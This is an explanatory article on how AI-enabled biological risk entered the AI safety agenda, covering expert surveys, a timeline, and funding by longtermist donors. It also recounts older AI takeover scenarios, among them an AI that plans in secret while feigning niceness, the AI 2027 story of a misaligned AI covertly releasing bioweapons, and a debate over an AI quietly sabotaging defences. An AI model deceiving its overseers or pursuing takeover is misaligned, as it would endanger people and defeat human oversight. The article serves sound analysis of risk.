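# Biosecurity experts and the rise of AI-enabled biological risk on the AI safety agenda

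## What changed after 2022, and the terms needed to follow it

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence helps people cause serious harm with biology, above all by making it easier to produce a pathogen that could start a pandemic. It falls within both AI safety, the study of how advanced AI systems might do large-scale harm and how to prevent it, and biosecurity, the work of preventing the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents and preparing for it. Before 2022, people who wrote about AI risk mostly mentioned biological weapons as one way a hostile AI might defeat humanity. By 2026, the heads of leading AI companies were telling legislators that people might use AI to make such weapons, and the head of a British intelligence service was giving a similar warning. The causes of this change are hard to separate because several plausible ones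 arose within about four years of each other.

### The basic terms

People who fear a catastrophe from AI usually describe two routes to it, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend, and the worry is that a capable enough misaligned system would escape human control. The British government organized its 2023 AI Safety Summit around this division. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) lists the summit's two themes as misuse, with biological and cyber attacks as the examples, and loss of control.

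Biological weapons fall on both sides of that line. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, a guide to the worst scenarios, lists them under both headings because people could make them with AI's help or a rogue AI could develop them. A count of how often AI safety writers mention bioweapons would therefore miss much of what happened after 2022, because the weapons were already in the literature and the change was in who used them, from the machine to a person.

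These debates involve two kinds of AI system. A language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, learns from enormous amounts of text and produces text in reply. A biological design tool learns from biological data, such as protein or genome sequences. The main fear about language models is that they could coach someone without training, while design tools could help a trained person make something new. According to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026), a Stanford team reported in August 2026 that it had designed a synthetic virus using a different kind of generative AI from the chatbots.

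A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Red-teaming means having experts test a system by trying to get harmful results from it. A wet lab is a laboratory where people handle real biological material rather than work on a computer. Someone who gets a correct answer from a model still has to grow a living culture in the lab. Much of the later argument is about uplift (how much more likely a person is to succeed with AI than with the next best resource) and tacit knowledge (skill that comes with practice and that written instructions do not fully convey).

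CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, which policymakers group together. Some add an E for explosives. The grouping is convenient for governments, but it makes concern about biology alone harder to measure.

### Biological risk in 2021 and in 2026

In December 2021 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2021), which became one of the most cited lists of dangers from language models. It describes 21 risks in six groups. The group for malicious uses has four entries: disinformation, fraud and manipulation, code for cyberattacks and weapons, and surveillance and censorship. None of the four covers biology. The "viruses" mentioned in the abstract are computer viruses, and the weapons discussed in the paper are autonomous ones that run on code.

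This may not reflect indifference, because Weidinger and colleagues deliberately left out risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and referred readers to the literature on existential risk for some of those. They may have considered pathogens and judged them out of scope. But around 2021, the main worry in that literature was misaligned systems taking control. Deliberate misuse was one of several scenarios, and did not necessarily involve biology.

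The best source for 2026 derives from the DeepMind list, so the two can be compared more closely than such sources usually can. Peter Slattery and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) merged dozens of earlier lists into *The AI risk repository* (2024), starting from a later version of DeepMind's scheme. The University of Queensland and MIT FutureTech, a research group at MIT, then used the repository's 24 categories as the questionnaire for a survey. The category closest to DeepMind's entry on code for cyberattacks and weapons is now "Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm". Its definition, which MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reproduces, includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

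In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts on these categories between September and November 2025. They ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and may then revise their answers. For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the five years to 2030. "Catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation. Experts answered once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that both make reasonable, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risk.

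| Risk category | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, current practice | With cost-effective mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

A category that did not include biology in 2021 now names it and ranks near the top, slightly above misalignment, which has preoccupied the field for longer. The 21% covers the whole category, including malware and autonomous weapons, and the experts gave no separate figure for biology, so it should not be read as the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic. An outcome can also count without any deaths, as a cyberattack that cost $100 billion would. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) opened with a one-in-five chance of harm that "could kill millions",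 which goes beyond what the experts were asked to judge. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) cautioned that the percentages cannot be added together because the categories overlap.

The ratings may also reflect who answered. Experts rated only the risks they knew, which left between 34 and 163 people per category, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists tend to give higher odds of extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. One question avoids part of this problem because all the experts saw all 24 risks and chose the three that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, ahead of power centralisation at 23.5%, but only 26.8% of the panel chose them.

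In July 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that its journalists had privately asked almost every AI leader they met which AI risk worried them most, and almost all named a killer pathogen. This is the most striking report about biology in particular, but also the hardest to check, because Axios gave no count and attached no names to the answers. It also called the scenario plausible, not likely. Other evidence from the same months supports the report. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% of them thought AI was already meaningfully raising the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, or would within two to three years. Even people who worry more about other AI risks now cite biological weapons. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats loss of control as the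 default result of superintelligence, but biological weapons are the only kind of weapon it names when it discusses misuse.

Many scientists think existing controls are enough, according to *AIが生物兵器を生む日* (roughly, "the day AI gives birth to biological weapons"), a Japanese-language article MIT Technology Review published in September 2026.

### Timeline

- 11 March 2020: The World Health Organization declares COVID-19 a pandemic.
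- December 2021: Weidinger and colleagues publish their list of 21 language model risks, with no biology among the malicious uses.
- March 2022: Scientists report that a drug-discovery AI, turned to the opposite purpose, proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in six hours, a result MIT Technology Review still cited in 2026.
- 30 November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT.
- 14 March 2023: OpenAI releases GPT-4 and discloses that outside experts, some of them in biological risk, red-teamed it.
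- 25 July 2023: Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warns a US Senate subcommittee that AI could widen access to biological attacks within two to three years.
- 1 November 2023: Britain opens the AI Safety Summit, with misuse and loss of control as its themes.
- 22 May 2025: Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, because it cannot rule out that the model would help people make CBRN weapons.
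- June 2026: AI company heads ask the US Congress to require screening of synthetic DNA sales, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.
- 10 September 2026: Anthropic discloses that it disrupted five cases in which people used its models in ways that could support biological weapons work.
- 13 October 2026: Ken McCallum, head of the British security service MI5, warns that AI could change the biological weapons threat, according to EconoTimes' *MI5 Warns AI Could Change Biological Weapons Threat as UK Assesses Risks*.

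The alarm had formed by the end of 2023, well before anyone could point to cases like those of September 2026. Those cases are ambiguous. Two of the five involved research that makes dangerous viruses more potent in order to study them, and Anthropic took the five as evidence that researchers linked to hostile states get around its access controls, not that an attack with Claude's help was imminent. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, found that models had become better at biology questions. EconoTimes reports that the institute also found they still struggled to design a plasmid (a small ring of DNA that biologists use to carry genes) from start to finish.

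### Four explanations and what each would lead us to expect

Perhaps specialists in pandemics and biological weapons put biological risk on the AI safety agenda when they took posts in AI companies, research institutes and funding bodies. If this were the main cause, the specialists should have approached the companies, and done so before any model gave worrying answers. If a company recruited a virologist because a model had already frightened its testers, then the concern caused the hiring. Organisations with few such specialists should also have paid less attention to biology, even where their models were just as capable. The experts who red-teamed GPT-4 were at work before its release in March 2023, which is early enough to fit this explanation, but the date does not show whether they approached OpenAI or OpenAI approached them.

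The pandemic is the most obvious explanation. COVID-19 killed millions of people and showed how badly prepared governments were, so it probably had some effect on what people feared from AI. If that effect was direct, attention should have risen from 2020 onward, including among people who had no contact with biosecurity experts and no access to advanced models. The DeepMind list is slight evidence against this, because it was written between autumn 2020 and summer 2021, in the middle of the pandemic, and the malicious uses it covered were things like propaganda and fraud. A delayed effect is harder to test. The pandemic may have done little to AI safety by itself but made officials and the public more willing to listen when the warnings came in 2023. If so, people should cite COVID-19 when they explain their decisions, and the warnings should have received less attention in countries or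 institutions that the pandemic had affected only lightly.

Another possible explanation is that the models became dangerous, or looked as if they soon would. If so, attention should have followed test results, rising after each model that did markedly better at biology. Companies with weaker models should have worried less and later. People with no background in biosecurity and no ties to government should have reached the same conclusion from the same results, and reassuring results should have made them less worried. This explanation is hard to test because it includes dangers that were only forecast. When Amodei addressed the Senate in July 2023, he warned about models two or three years away. If forecasts of capability count as capability, almost any order of events will fit. This explanation therefore needs a stricter test than the others, one that requires the forecasts to rest on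 measurements someone had made at the time.

Governments may also have preferred to focus on biological risk. A terrorist with a pathogen is a familiar kind of threat, covered by existing agencies and laws, whereas a misaligned AI has no precedent and no responsible ministry. If this preference were the main cause, we would expect officials to have asked companies about biology before companies raised it with them. We would also expect biological risk to feature more in documents written for governments than in discussions among AI researchers, and to have stayed marginal wherever governments took no interest. The private answers that Axios collected count somewhat against this explanation, since company leaders apparently name the pathogen as their main fear even when no official is present, although they were still speaking to a journalist. Companies did petition legislators in the June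 2026 letter, but that was more than two years after the British summit, so the letter is not evidence of who raised the matter first.

Comparing biology with cyberattacks helps test all four explanations. The organisers of the 2023 summit named biological and cyber attacks together, and the 2026 survey puts them in one category. Better models and governments' preference for concrete threats would raise concern about both, while a pandemic or an influx of biosecurity experts would raise concern about biology only. But DeepMind's 2021 list already included cyberattacks and not biology, so anyone who attributes the whole change to capabilities or governments has to explain why concern about biology caught up.

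The four causes may also have depended on one another. A language model's answer about virology alarms only readers who can tell that it is correct, and they are usually biologists whom someone has already hired or invited to review such answers. This makes it harder to establish whether attention would have risen if any one of the causes had been absent.

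## Biological weapons as an example in AI risk writing before ChatGPT

Before ChatGPT, most of the texts that shaped thinking about AI takeover used biology to illustrate how a computer program could physically harm people. The writers wanted to show that a capable enough AI could defeat humanity by some means. They expected that conclusion to hold even if biology proved to be the wrong means, so they seldom needed anyone to check their virology.

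### What biology does in each text

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute in California, wrote in a draft chapter that he could find no major earlier works on AI as a global catastrophic risk (Yudkowsky, 2006). The chapter was published in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic. Its takeover scenario starts with biology. An AI works out how proteins fold, has commercial laboratories make molecules to its design, and uses them as a first step towards microscopic machines that can build better machines.

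Nobody catches a disease in Yudkowsky's scenario. The threat came from nanotechnology, and biology gave a program with no body a way to start acting on the physical world, because laboratories already took orders of this kind. Yudkowsky guessed that the laboratory step might take about a week. He also said that the scenario was merely something he had thought of, and that an AI running at a million times human speed would have the equivalent of more than 19,000 years to think during that week and might well find something better.

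The philosopher Nick Bostrom reprinted the scenario in *Superintelligence* (2014), the book that brought these ideas to a wide public. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's summary of the chapter, Bostrom's own takeover story has four phases. First, researchers build an AI that helps to improve itself. The AI then becomes the main force behind its own improvement, and its abilities grow rapidly. Next it plans in secret while pretending to be nice, and finally it acts openly. Along the way it acquires what Bostrom calls superpowers, which are abilities, such as hacking, social manipulation and technology research, that substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined.

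Bostrom included biology under the technology research superpower rather than listing it separately, as something the AI might use in the open phase. He suggested a weapon based on self-replicating biotechnology or nanotechnology, because a microscopic initial stock could multiply to cover the globe, but he thought an AI that good at research could probably devise more effective ways of killing.

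Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, wrote even less about biology in June 2022. *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, published on his blog Cold Takes, mentions bioweapons twice, both times in brackets after "e.g.", as an example of the weapons AI systems might develop. The essay's argument rests on an estimate of how many AI systems could run at once. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level AI would take 10^30 computing operations and that running it would take 10^14 operations a second. The computers used for training could then run the system for 10^16 seconds, or roughly 300 million years, which is equivalent to running some 300 million copies for a year each. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces. Copies that earned money could rent more computers and multiply further. Karnofsky thought that a hostile population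 of that size, with human-like skills, would threaten civilization whatever weapon it used.

### An argument that does not depend on its example

These texts differ on how clever the AI has to be, but they share an argument:

1. AI systems may come to far exceed humans in ability, or to match them in ability and rival them in numbers and resources.
2. AI systems with that advantage, if they set out to defeat humanity, would find some physical means of doing it.
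3. An engineered pathogen, or some other product of biology, is one plausible means.
4. Therefore such AI systems could defeat humanity if they set out to.

The conclusion doesn't depend on the line about biology. It is also conditional, because it leaves open whether any AI would want to attack. Karnofsky left that question for later essays, and Yudkowsky warned against skipping it. In his example, a superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but that ability doesn't imply that the future will be full of giant cheesecakes.

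The argument depends mostly on the claim that the AI would find some means, which the writers supported by analogy. Yudkowsky's chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume compares this to chess against a stronger player. The weaker player cannot predict the moves, since anyone who could would play at least as well, but can predict the result. Humans similarly beat stronger and faster animals by changing the terms of the contest. Yudkowsky wrote in the draft, "We invented the battleground on which we defeated lions and wolves." On this view, showing that one biological plan would fail does not show that the AI would fail, because that plan was only one guess at what the AI might do.

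Probability theory also supports the same reply. A story in which an AI defeats humanity with a pathogen cannot be more likely than the claim that an AI defeats humanity, though people often judge the more detailed story likelier. Yudkowsky gave this warning just before presenting his own scenario. Suppose, for illustration, that an AI had five independent routes to victory, one of them biological, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.8^5, about 67%. Without the biological route, it is 1 − 0.8^4, about 59%.

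That sum assumes the five routes are independent. If they all fail for the same reason, for instance because each needs years of experiments that people would notice, then one objection rules out all five. So the reply that the example is replaceable works well against objections specific to biology, such as the existence of vaccines, but poorly against objections to physical action in general. If the reply is used to defend the claim even after every example has failed, only the analogies are left to support it. Chess is a weak analogy in one respect, because both players can see the whole board and know all the rules, whereas a scientist, human or not, has to discover the rules by experiment.

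Someone who thought this way had little reason to consult a biologist. A biologist can judge whether a method would work with present knowledge, but the AI in these stories knows more biology than any biologist. The uncertainties that mattered were how fast an AI could improve itself and what goals it would end up with, which were questions for computer scientists and philosophers. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described the Singularity Institute's purpose as reducing the risk from an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which machines make themselves smarter.

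Yudkowsky held that the one indispensable protection was an AI that does not want to hurt people. Tighter controls on laboratories would close only one route of attack, and a superintelligence would look for another.

### Time, survivors and defences

The most serious objection is that an AI that thinks a million times faster than a person would still have to wait for the result of each experiment, because cells grow and chemicals react at their own pace. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that a superintelligence would have to run physical tests but doubt that these would hinder it much. As evidence that remarkable machines are possible, they point to algae, which are solar-powered factories a few thousandths of a millimetre across that can double their numbers in less than a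 day. Algae are good evidence that such machines can exist, but the objection is about how many rounds of trial and error it takes to design a new one, and they are much weaker evidence about that.

A pathogen would also be unlikely to kill everyone. The Black Death, among the worst epidemics on record, left at least half of Europe alive. Writers who warn of AI takeover can accept this, because an AI could win without killing everyone. In his Cold Takes essay, Karnofsky counts humanity as defeated if AI systems have killed, enslaved or forcibly contained everyone. A pandemic that broke organized resistance might let AI systems defeat the survivors by other means.

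The fullest dispute about defences came after ChatGPT, but it concerned a scenario of the older type. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a forecast in story form. In its darker ending, a misaligned AI secretly infects almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons in mid-2030, triggers them all at once, and sends drones after the survivors. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected that the scenario gave the AI godlike technology but left everyone else's defences about where they were. He pointed out that people in the same story cure cancer by 2029, and argued that a world able to do that could also clean its indoor air, detect unfamiliar viruses early and strengthen people's immune systems.

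Buterin roughly estimated that cleaner air might cut transmission by a factor of 4, prompt warning of infection by a factor of 3, and better immunity by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. He gave a range of 10 to 20 and said that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles. By the usual estimates, someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so a twentyfold cut would stop the disease, but after a tenfold cut each case would still cause more than one new case and measles would keep spreading. Buterin thought a war fought with AI-designed pathogens would be extremely dangerous, but that a good chance of even partial failure could deter an AI that already held a powerful position and had much to lose.

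The replies collected under Kokotajlo's post *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (2025) barely discuss virology. Abram Demski, an AI safety researcher, argued that the biological weapon was a replaceable example, since a superintelligence would probably choose a better method than any that people could think of. His stronger point was that AI systems would also build the defences, and in the scenario all the best systems are on the same side. They could fail to build whatever would stop them, or build it badly.

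Kokotajlo suspected that a real takeover would be messier than the story, more like a war than a single strike. He also conceded that a friendly AI of similar strength could foil any particular plan, including one that used bioweapons. But he expected power to be too concentrated by then for such a rival to exist, and he feared that defenders six months behind would lose. Tom Davidson, who studies the risk of AI takeover, replied that a six-month lag would matter little if the physical infrastructure for a takeover took years to build.

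They also disagreed about whether anyone would notice the sabotage. Davidson proposed asking the AI and human experts separately for their 50 best ideas for defence, and becoming suspicious if the AI had missed an excellent one. Kokotajlo thought the staff would never agree on whether the omission showed malice or a reasonable difference in priorities. They differ over how far the leading AI is ahead of its rivals and its overseers. Buterin had set a similar condition on his own argument, which assumes that the attacking AI does not control every police force, cannot hack every defence at once, and has not persuaded people that they need no defences. The air filters would fail without those conditions, but with them an AI would have trouble using most other weapons too. Even this unusually detailed argument about a bioweapon therefore depended on the balance of power between AI systems.

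### When the attacker is a person

The concern that spread after 2022 was that AI could help a person carry out a biological attack. A person following a single plan needs every step to work, whereas a superintelligence with many routes open to it needs only one of them to work. Suppose the plan has ten steps, and the person has one try at each and an 80% chance of succeeding at it. The chance of completing all ten is 0.8^10, or about 11%. An AI that made one step certain would raise this only to 13%, but an AI that raised the chance of success at every step to 90% would raise it to 35%. If the person cannot do one of the steps at all, because it takes hands-on skill they lack or a material that nobody will sell them, the plan will fail however much the AI helps with the other nine.

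The size of the risk now depends on details that writers on AI takeover could leave out: which steps stop people from making a biological weapon, whether written advice helps with those steps, and what is hard to buy. The people who know these details are those who have worked in laboratories or studied failed weapons programmes. Turchin and Denkenberger had argued in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* that a different kind of catastrophe dominates at each level of AI power. An assistant that explains laboratory work can be dangerous well before any system could defeat humanity by itself, and its dangers can be measured on models that already exist.

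The remedies also change when the danger is a person using the AI. Yudkowsky considered an AI with no wish to hurt anyone the indispensable protection, but an AI that faithfully does what its user asks does not protect against a user who wants a weapon. Screening DNA orders may block an amateur's only route to a weapon, whereas a superintelligence would have many others.

The cosmologist Martin Rees had already warned of human attackers in 2008. In his foreword to Bostrom and Cirkovic's volume, he wrote that biological expertise would become accessible to millions, and that an attack would then take "just a fanatic or a weirdo". He expected the world to face this within ten to twenty years. Rees treated superintelligent machines as a separate and more distant matter. The editors also kept the subjects apart, placing AI under unintended consequences, in the chapter after the one on plagues,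 and biosecurity under hostile acts. The philosopher Toby Ord still gave the two risks separate estimates in 2020. By March 2022 the scientists who had turned a drug-discovery AI towards toxic molecules had shown what a person might do with such a tool. But three months later Karnofsky was trying to move readers away from their instinct that the danger lay in human misuse and towards the idea that AI itself might attack.

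## How biosecurity researchers funded by longtermists moved into AI risk work

By 2020, many of the people most worried about AI and many of those most worried about engineered pandemics belonged to the same small community. They were longtermists, who believe that protecting the long-run future, for instance from human extinction, is a key moral priority. Many also belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. Someone who thinks this way chooses a field from a list of threats to humanity's future, so changing fields later is fairly easy.

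### Ord's two estimates

Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, put numbers on such a list in *The Precipice*, published in March 2020. He estimated about a 1 in 6 chance of an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential, within a century. He put the risk from AI at 1 in 10 and from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, which together made up most of the total. Ord explained the figures in a podcast interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), for 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice to people who want to work on such problems.

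Ord reached his 10% figure for AI by multiplying two guesses. He gave a 50% chance that people would build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that humanity would then lose control of its future.

The figure for engineered pandemics is harder to reconstruct. Ord began with natural risks, which can be estimated from the past. *Homo sapiens* has survived for about 2,000 centuries. If natural causes had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each century, the chance of surviving this long would have been 0.99^2000, or about two in a billion. The natural risk must therefore be small, and he put natural pandemics at 1 in 10,000. He put engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, more than 300 times higher, because evolution selects pathogens for spreading, whereas a person who designs one may want to kill everybody. That is a good reason to think the engineered risk is larger,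 but it doesn't explain why he chose 1 in 30 rather than, say, 1 in 3,000.

*Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's caveat that his numbers were meant to show the right order of magnitude. His estimates for AI and pandemics differ by only a factor of three, so on that reading they hardly rank AI above pandemics, and a reader who accepted one had reason to take the other seriously. But *Exaggerating the risks*, a series of critical essays, points out that Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, two biosecurity researchers at Ord's institute, had published many estimates that were orders of magnitude lower than those of leading effective altruists. The series finds little credible support even for these lower estimates.

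The two estimates also covered separate events. The AI in Ord's book was the scheming superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom had described, while the engineered pandemics were caused by people. Almost four years later, in *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord added that language models could help people learn to make and release a dangerous pathogen. He discussed this under pandemics, not AI. He did not think it was a new kind of risk, because biotechnology was already spreading to people with less skill and simpler laboratories, and language models would speed that up.

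### A shared institute and a shared funder

Ord worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in April 2024. FHI had both a biosecurity group and AI researchers. In September 2017 it released three papers on catastrophic biological risk by Millett, Snyder-Beattie and two colleagues (Conn 2017, *The Future of Humanity Institute Releases Three Papers on Biorisks*). The biosecurity group also advised governments, and FHI's *Biosecurity Research Group* page mentions consultations with the US National Academy of Sciences and Britain's council on synthetic biology. *Proposal for a New UK National Institute for Biological Security*, by group members Nelson and Lewis (2020), urged Britain to prepare for accidental and deliberate releases as well as another natural pandemic.

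Snyder-Beattie, who has a doctorate in zoology, spent five years at FHI and became its director of research. He wrote a paper with Ord on the natural rate of extinction. He then moved to Open Philanthropy, where he led biosecurity grantmaking. Open Philanthropy mainly distributes the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. It renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and dates its funding of AI safety to 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It placed AI and biosecurity in one division for global catastrophic risks, though each had its own staff and budget.

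Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) traced much of the money that went to AI policy. These are the main grants it reported that bear on the move from biosecurity to AI, with the exact fellowship figure from Open Philanthropy's own records:

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before its 2019 launch | Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Georgetown University | $55 million | Emerging technology, mainly AI |
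| 2021 | CSET | $42 million | The same |
| January 2022 | Technology Policy Fellowship | $2,869,940 | AI and biosecurity |
| April 2023 | RAND | $5.5 million | AI |
| May 2023 | RAND | $10 million | Biosecurity |

### Fellowships and first jobs

Open Philanthropy funded the Technology Policy Fellowship ten months before the release of ChatGPT and listed the grant under both biosecurity and AI risk. The grant is the best evidence that the funder had linked the two subjects before language models caused widespread alarm. The fellowship placed 15 people in federal agencies, congressional offices and think tanks.

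The fellows' biographies, published by Open Philanthropy, weaken this evidence somewhat. Ten are AI fellows, five are biosecurity fellows, and nobody is both. Two of the biosecurity fellows went to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, one to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), one to the Pentagon's policy office and one to the US health department. Only one of the five, the physician Jassi Pannu, had previously held a job connected with AI, at Google AI. Pannu had also held a post at FHI. So in 2022 the programme gave people in the two fields the same sponsor and the same training, but it did not yet treat AI-enabled biological risk as a separate area of work.

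The fellowship later passed to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit started with Open Philanthropy's money. Politico found that by October 2023, the three senators who were Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's main deputies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow, at the agency that administers US export controls, studied whether those controls could reduce "converged AI and bio risks", according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. No biography from the 2022 class describes work on AI and biological risks together.

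Biosecurity had its own meeting places, some of them older than longtermism. The Johns Hopkins centre, founded in 1998 to work on civilian biodefence, runs an early-career fellowship called the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Initiative. Snyder-Beattie and Pannu both went through it, as did Jonas Sandbrink, whose career shows the whole route from biosecurity into AI work. The European Leadership Network, a security think tank, lists his work at FHI, a consultancy for NTI, and advisory posts on biosecurity at Google DeepMind and the British Cabinet Office. His 2023 Oxford doctorate had a supervisor in the Philosophy Faculty, which housed FHI.

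In June 2023, Sandbrink (2023) distinguished language models, which he expected to mainly help people who lacked knowledge, from biological design tools, which he expected to help sophisticated attackers. He thought GPT-4 could already supply information that might have let some historical weapons programmes succeed. He approached AI as a biosecurity researcher would, by starting from the attackers and asking what each of them lacked.

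Sandbrink's case shows that the route existed, but not whether he or DeepMind made the first approach, or whether that happened before or after the paper. His profile lists his posts without dates.

### Matheny and the two gifts to RAND

Jason Matheny made a similar move about fifteen years earlier. He was working on HIV prevention in India when he learned that scientists had built the polio virus from scratch, and he began to fear that someone would do the same with smallpox. According to RAND's *The Future Could Be Brilliant* (2022), he wrote to Andrew Marshall, who ran the Pentagon's office for long-range forecasting, and the reply led him into national security. Matheny worked at FHI and at the Center for Biosecurity, the Johns Hopkins center's name when it was based at another university. He published a paper on reducing the risk of human extinction in 2007 and joined IARPA, the research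 agency of the US intelligence services, in 2009. His early work there included better ways to detect biological weapons.

Matheny's work on AI also began long before ChatGPT. CSET's *Jason Matheny*, a short biography, records that he co-led the White House's plan for AI research in 2016 and joined its committee on AI in 2018. He founded CSET with Open Philanthropy's money, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021, and in July 2022 became head of RAND, a large policy research organisation that advises the US government. A month later he still used biology to explain his worries about technology in general. He said that making a virus from scratch cost about $100,000 while developing a vaccine cost more than $1 billion, giving an attacker a cost advantage of 10,000 to 1.

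Open Philanthropy's two gifts to RAND in spring 2023 came from separate programmes, but it let Matheny decide how to spend both. Luke Muehlhauser, who led the funder's work on AI governance, recommended the $5.5 million gift, and Open Philanthropy reported that Matheny used it for a training programme in technology policy and a research fund. Snyder-Beattie, who like Matheny was a former FHI researcher and had worked on biosecurity for years, recommended the biosecurity gift. Open Philanthropy later listed that gift as $14 million, rather than the $10 million in Politico's article, perhaps because it had added to the original sum. It gave RAND a further $10.5 million from the AI programme.

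In September 2023, within six months of the first gift, RAND information scientist Jeff Alstott told a Senate panel about existential risks from AI and stressed biosecurity. Alstott had worked with Matheny in the White House. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". That same month Matheny, the head of RAND, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company.

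### What the funder and the fellows deny

All the organisations involved deny that the money determined their conclusions. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that it had no active role in screening, training or placing the fellows, and that many of its grantees in AI policy did not share its concern about catastrophe. Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, said the fellowship pursued no particular policy goals and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. RAND pointed to its strict rules against influence by funders, and CSET said it chose its own research and recommendations. A spokesman for Senator Todd Young said the biosecurity fellow in his office had little to do with AI policy, so some biosecurity placements may not have been part of the shift.

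The fellows' opinions give the denials some support. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that the fellows held a wide range of views, and some have published essays against apocalyptic arguments about AI. Horizon has placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, and it says that the hosts alone decide what the fellows work on.

Critics answered that the arrangement itself was a conflict of interest. Tim Stretton of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight argued that fellows in Congress should not work on issues where their funder has a policy interest. Others, such as the AI researcher Deborah Raji, feared that the network would distract legislators from harms that AI already causes. Politico also found an August 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic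 risks. In the same document, Open Philanthropy welcomed ideological diversity and did not ask for a particular worldview.

There is no evidence in this record that the funder told researchers what to find, but a funder can also shape a field by choosing whom to support. Open Philanthropy gave RAND money to spend at Matheny's discretion because it was impressed by his earlier work. He had been writing about extinction since 2007 and needed no instructions to regard engineered pandemics as a priority. Even if the denials are true, the grants probably had a large effect on which subjects got attention in Washington.

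### Newcomers to AI, but seldom to the community

Whether outsiders widened the AI safety agenda depends on who counts as an outsider. Sandbrink and Snyder-Beattie trained in the life sciences and came to AI from biosecurity, but they had worked at Bostrom's institute, among colleagues who considered AI one of the chief threats to humanity's future. Matheny was not a newcomer to AI. Alstott, an information scientist, moved in the other direction and brought biology into testimony about AI. Younger people may fit neither pattern. Richard Moulange, whom 80,000 Hours interviewed as an expert on AI-enabled biological catastrophes, took a doctorate in machine learning for biological statistics and then became a manager for AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Nelson, who co-wrote FHI's 2020 proposal, went to the same think tank.

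Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, was arguably more of an outsider. He became known for proposing gene drives, which spread a chosen genetic change through a wild population, and for warning about their misuse. In 2022 he co-founded SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics and later built tests of what AI models know about virology. By June 2023 he and colleagues had described a class exercise in which students without scientific training questioned chatbots about pandemic pathogens. Esvelt's worry about publishing dangerous biological knowledge came from his own research, and it extended naturally to chatbots that could explain such knowledge to anyone. But he also had links to effective altruism, and longtermist donors supported SecureBio. The consultants at Gryphon Scientific also came from outside AI safety. They had advised the US government on biological risk for years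 before AI companies hired them.

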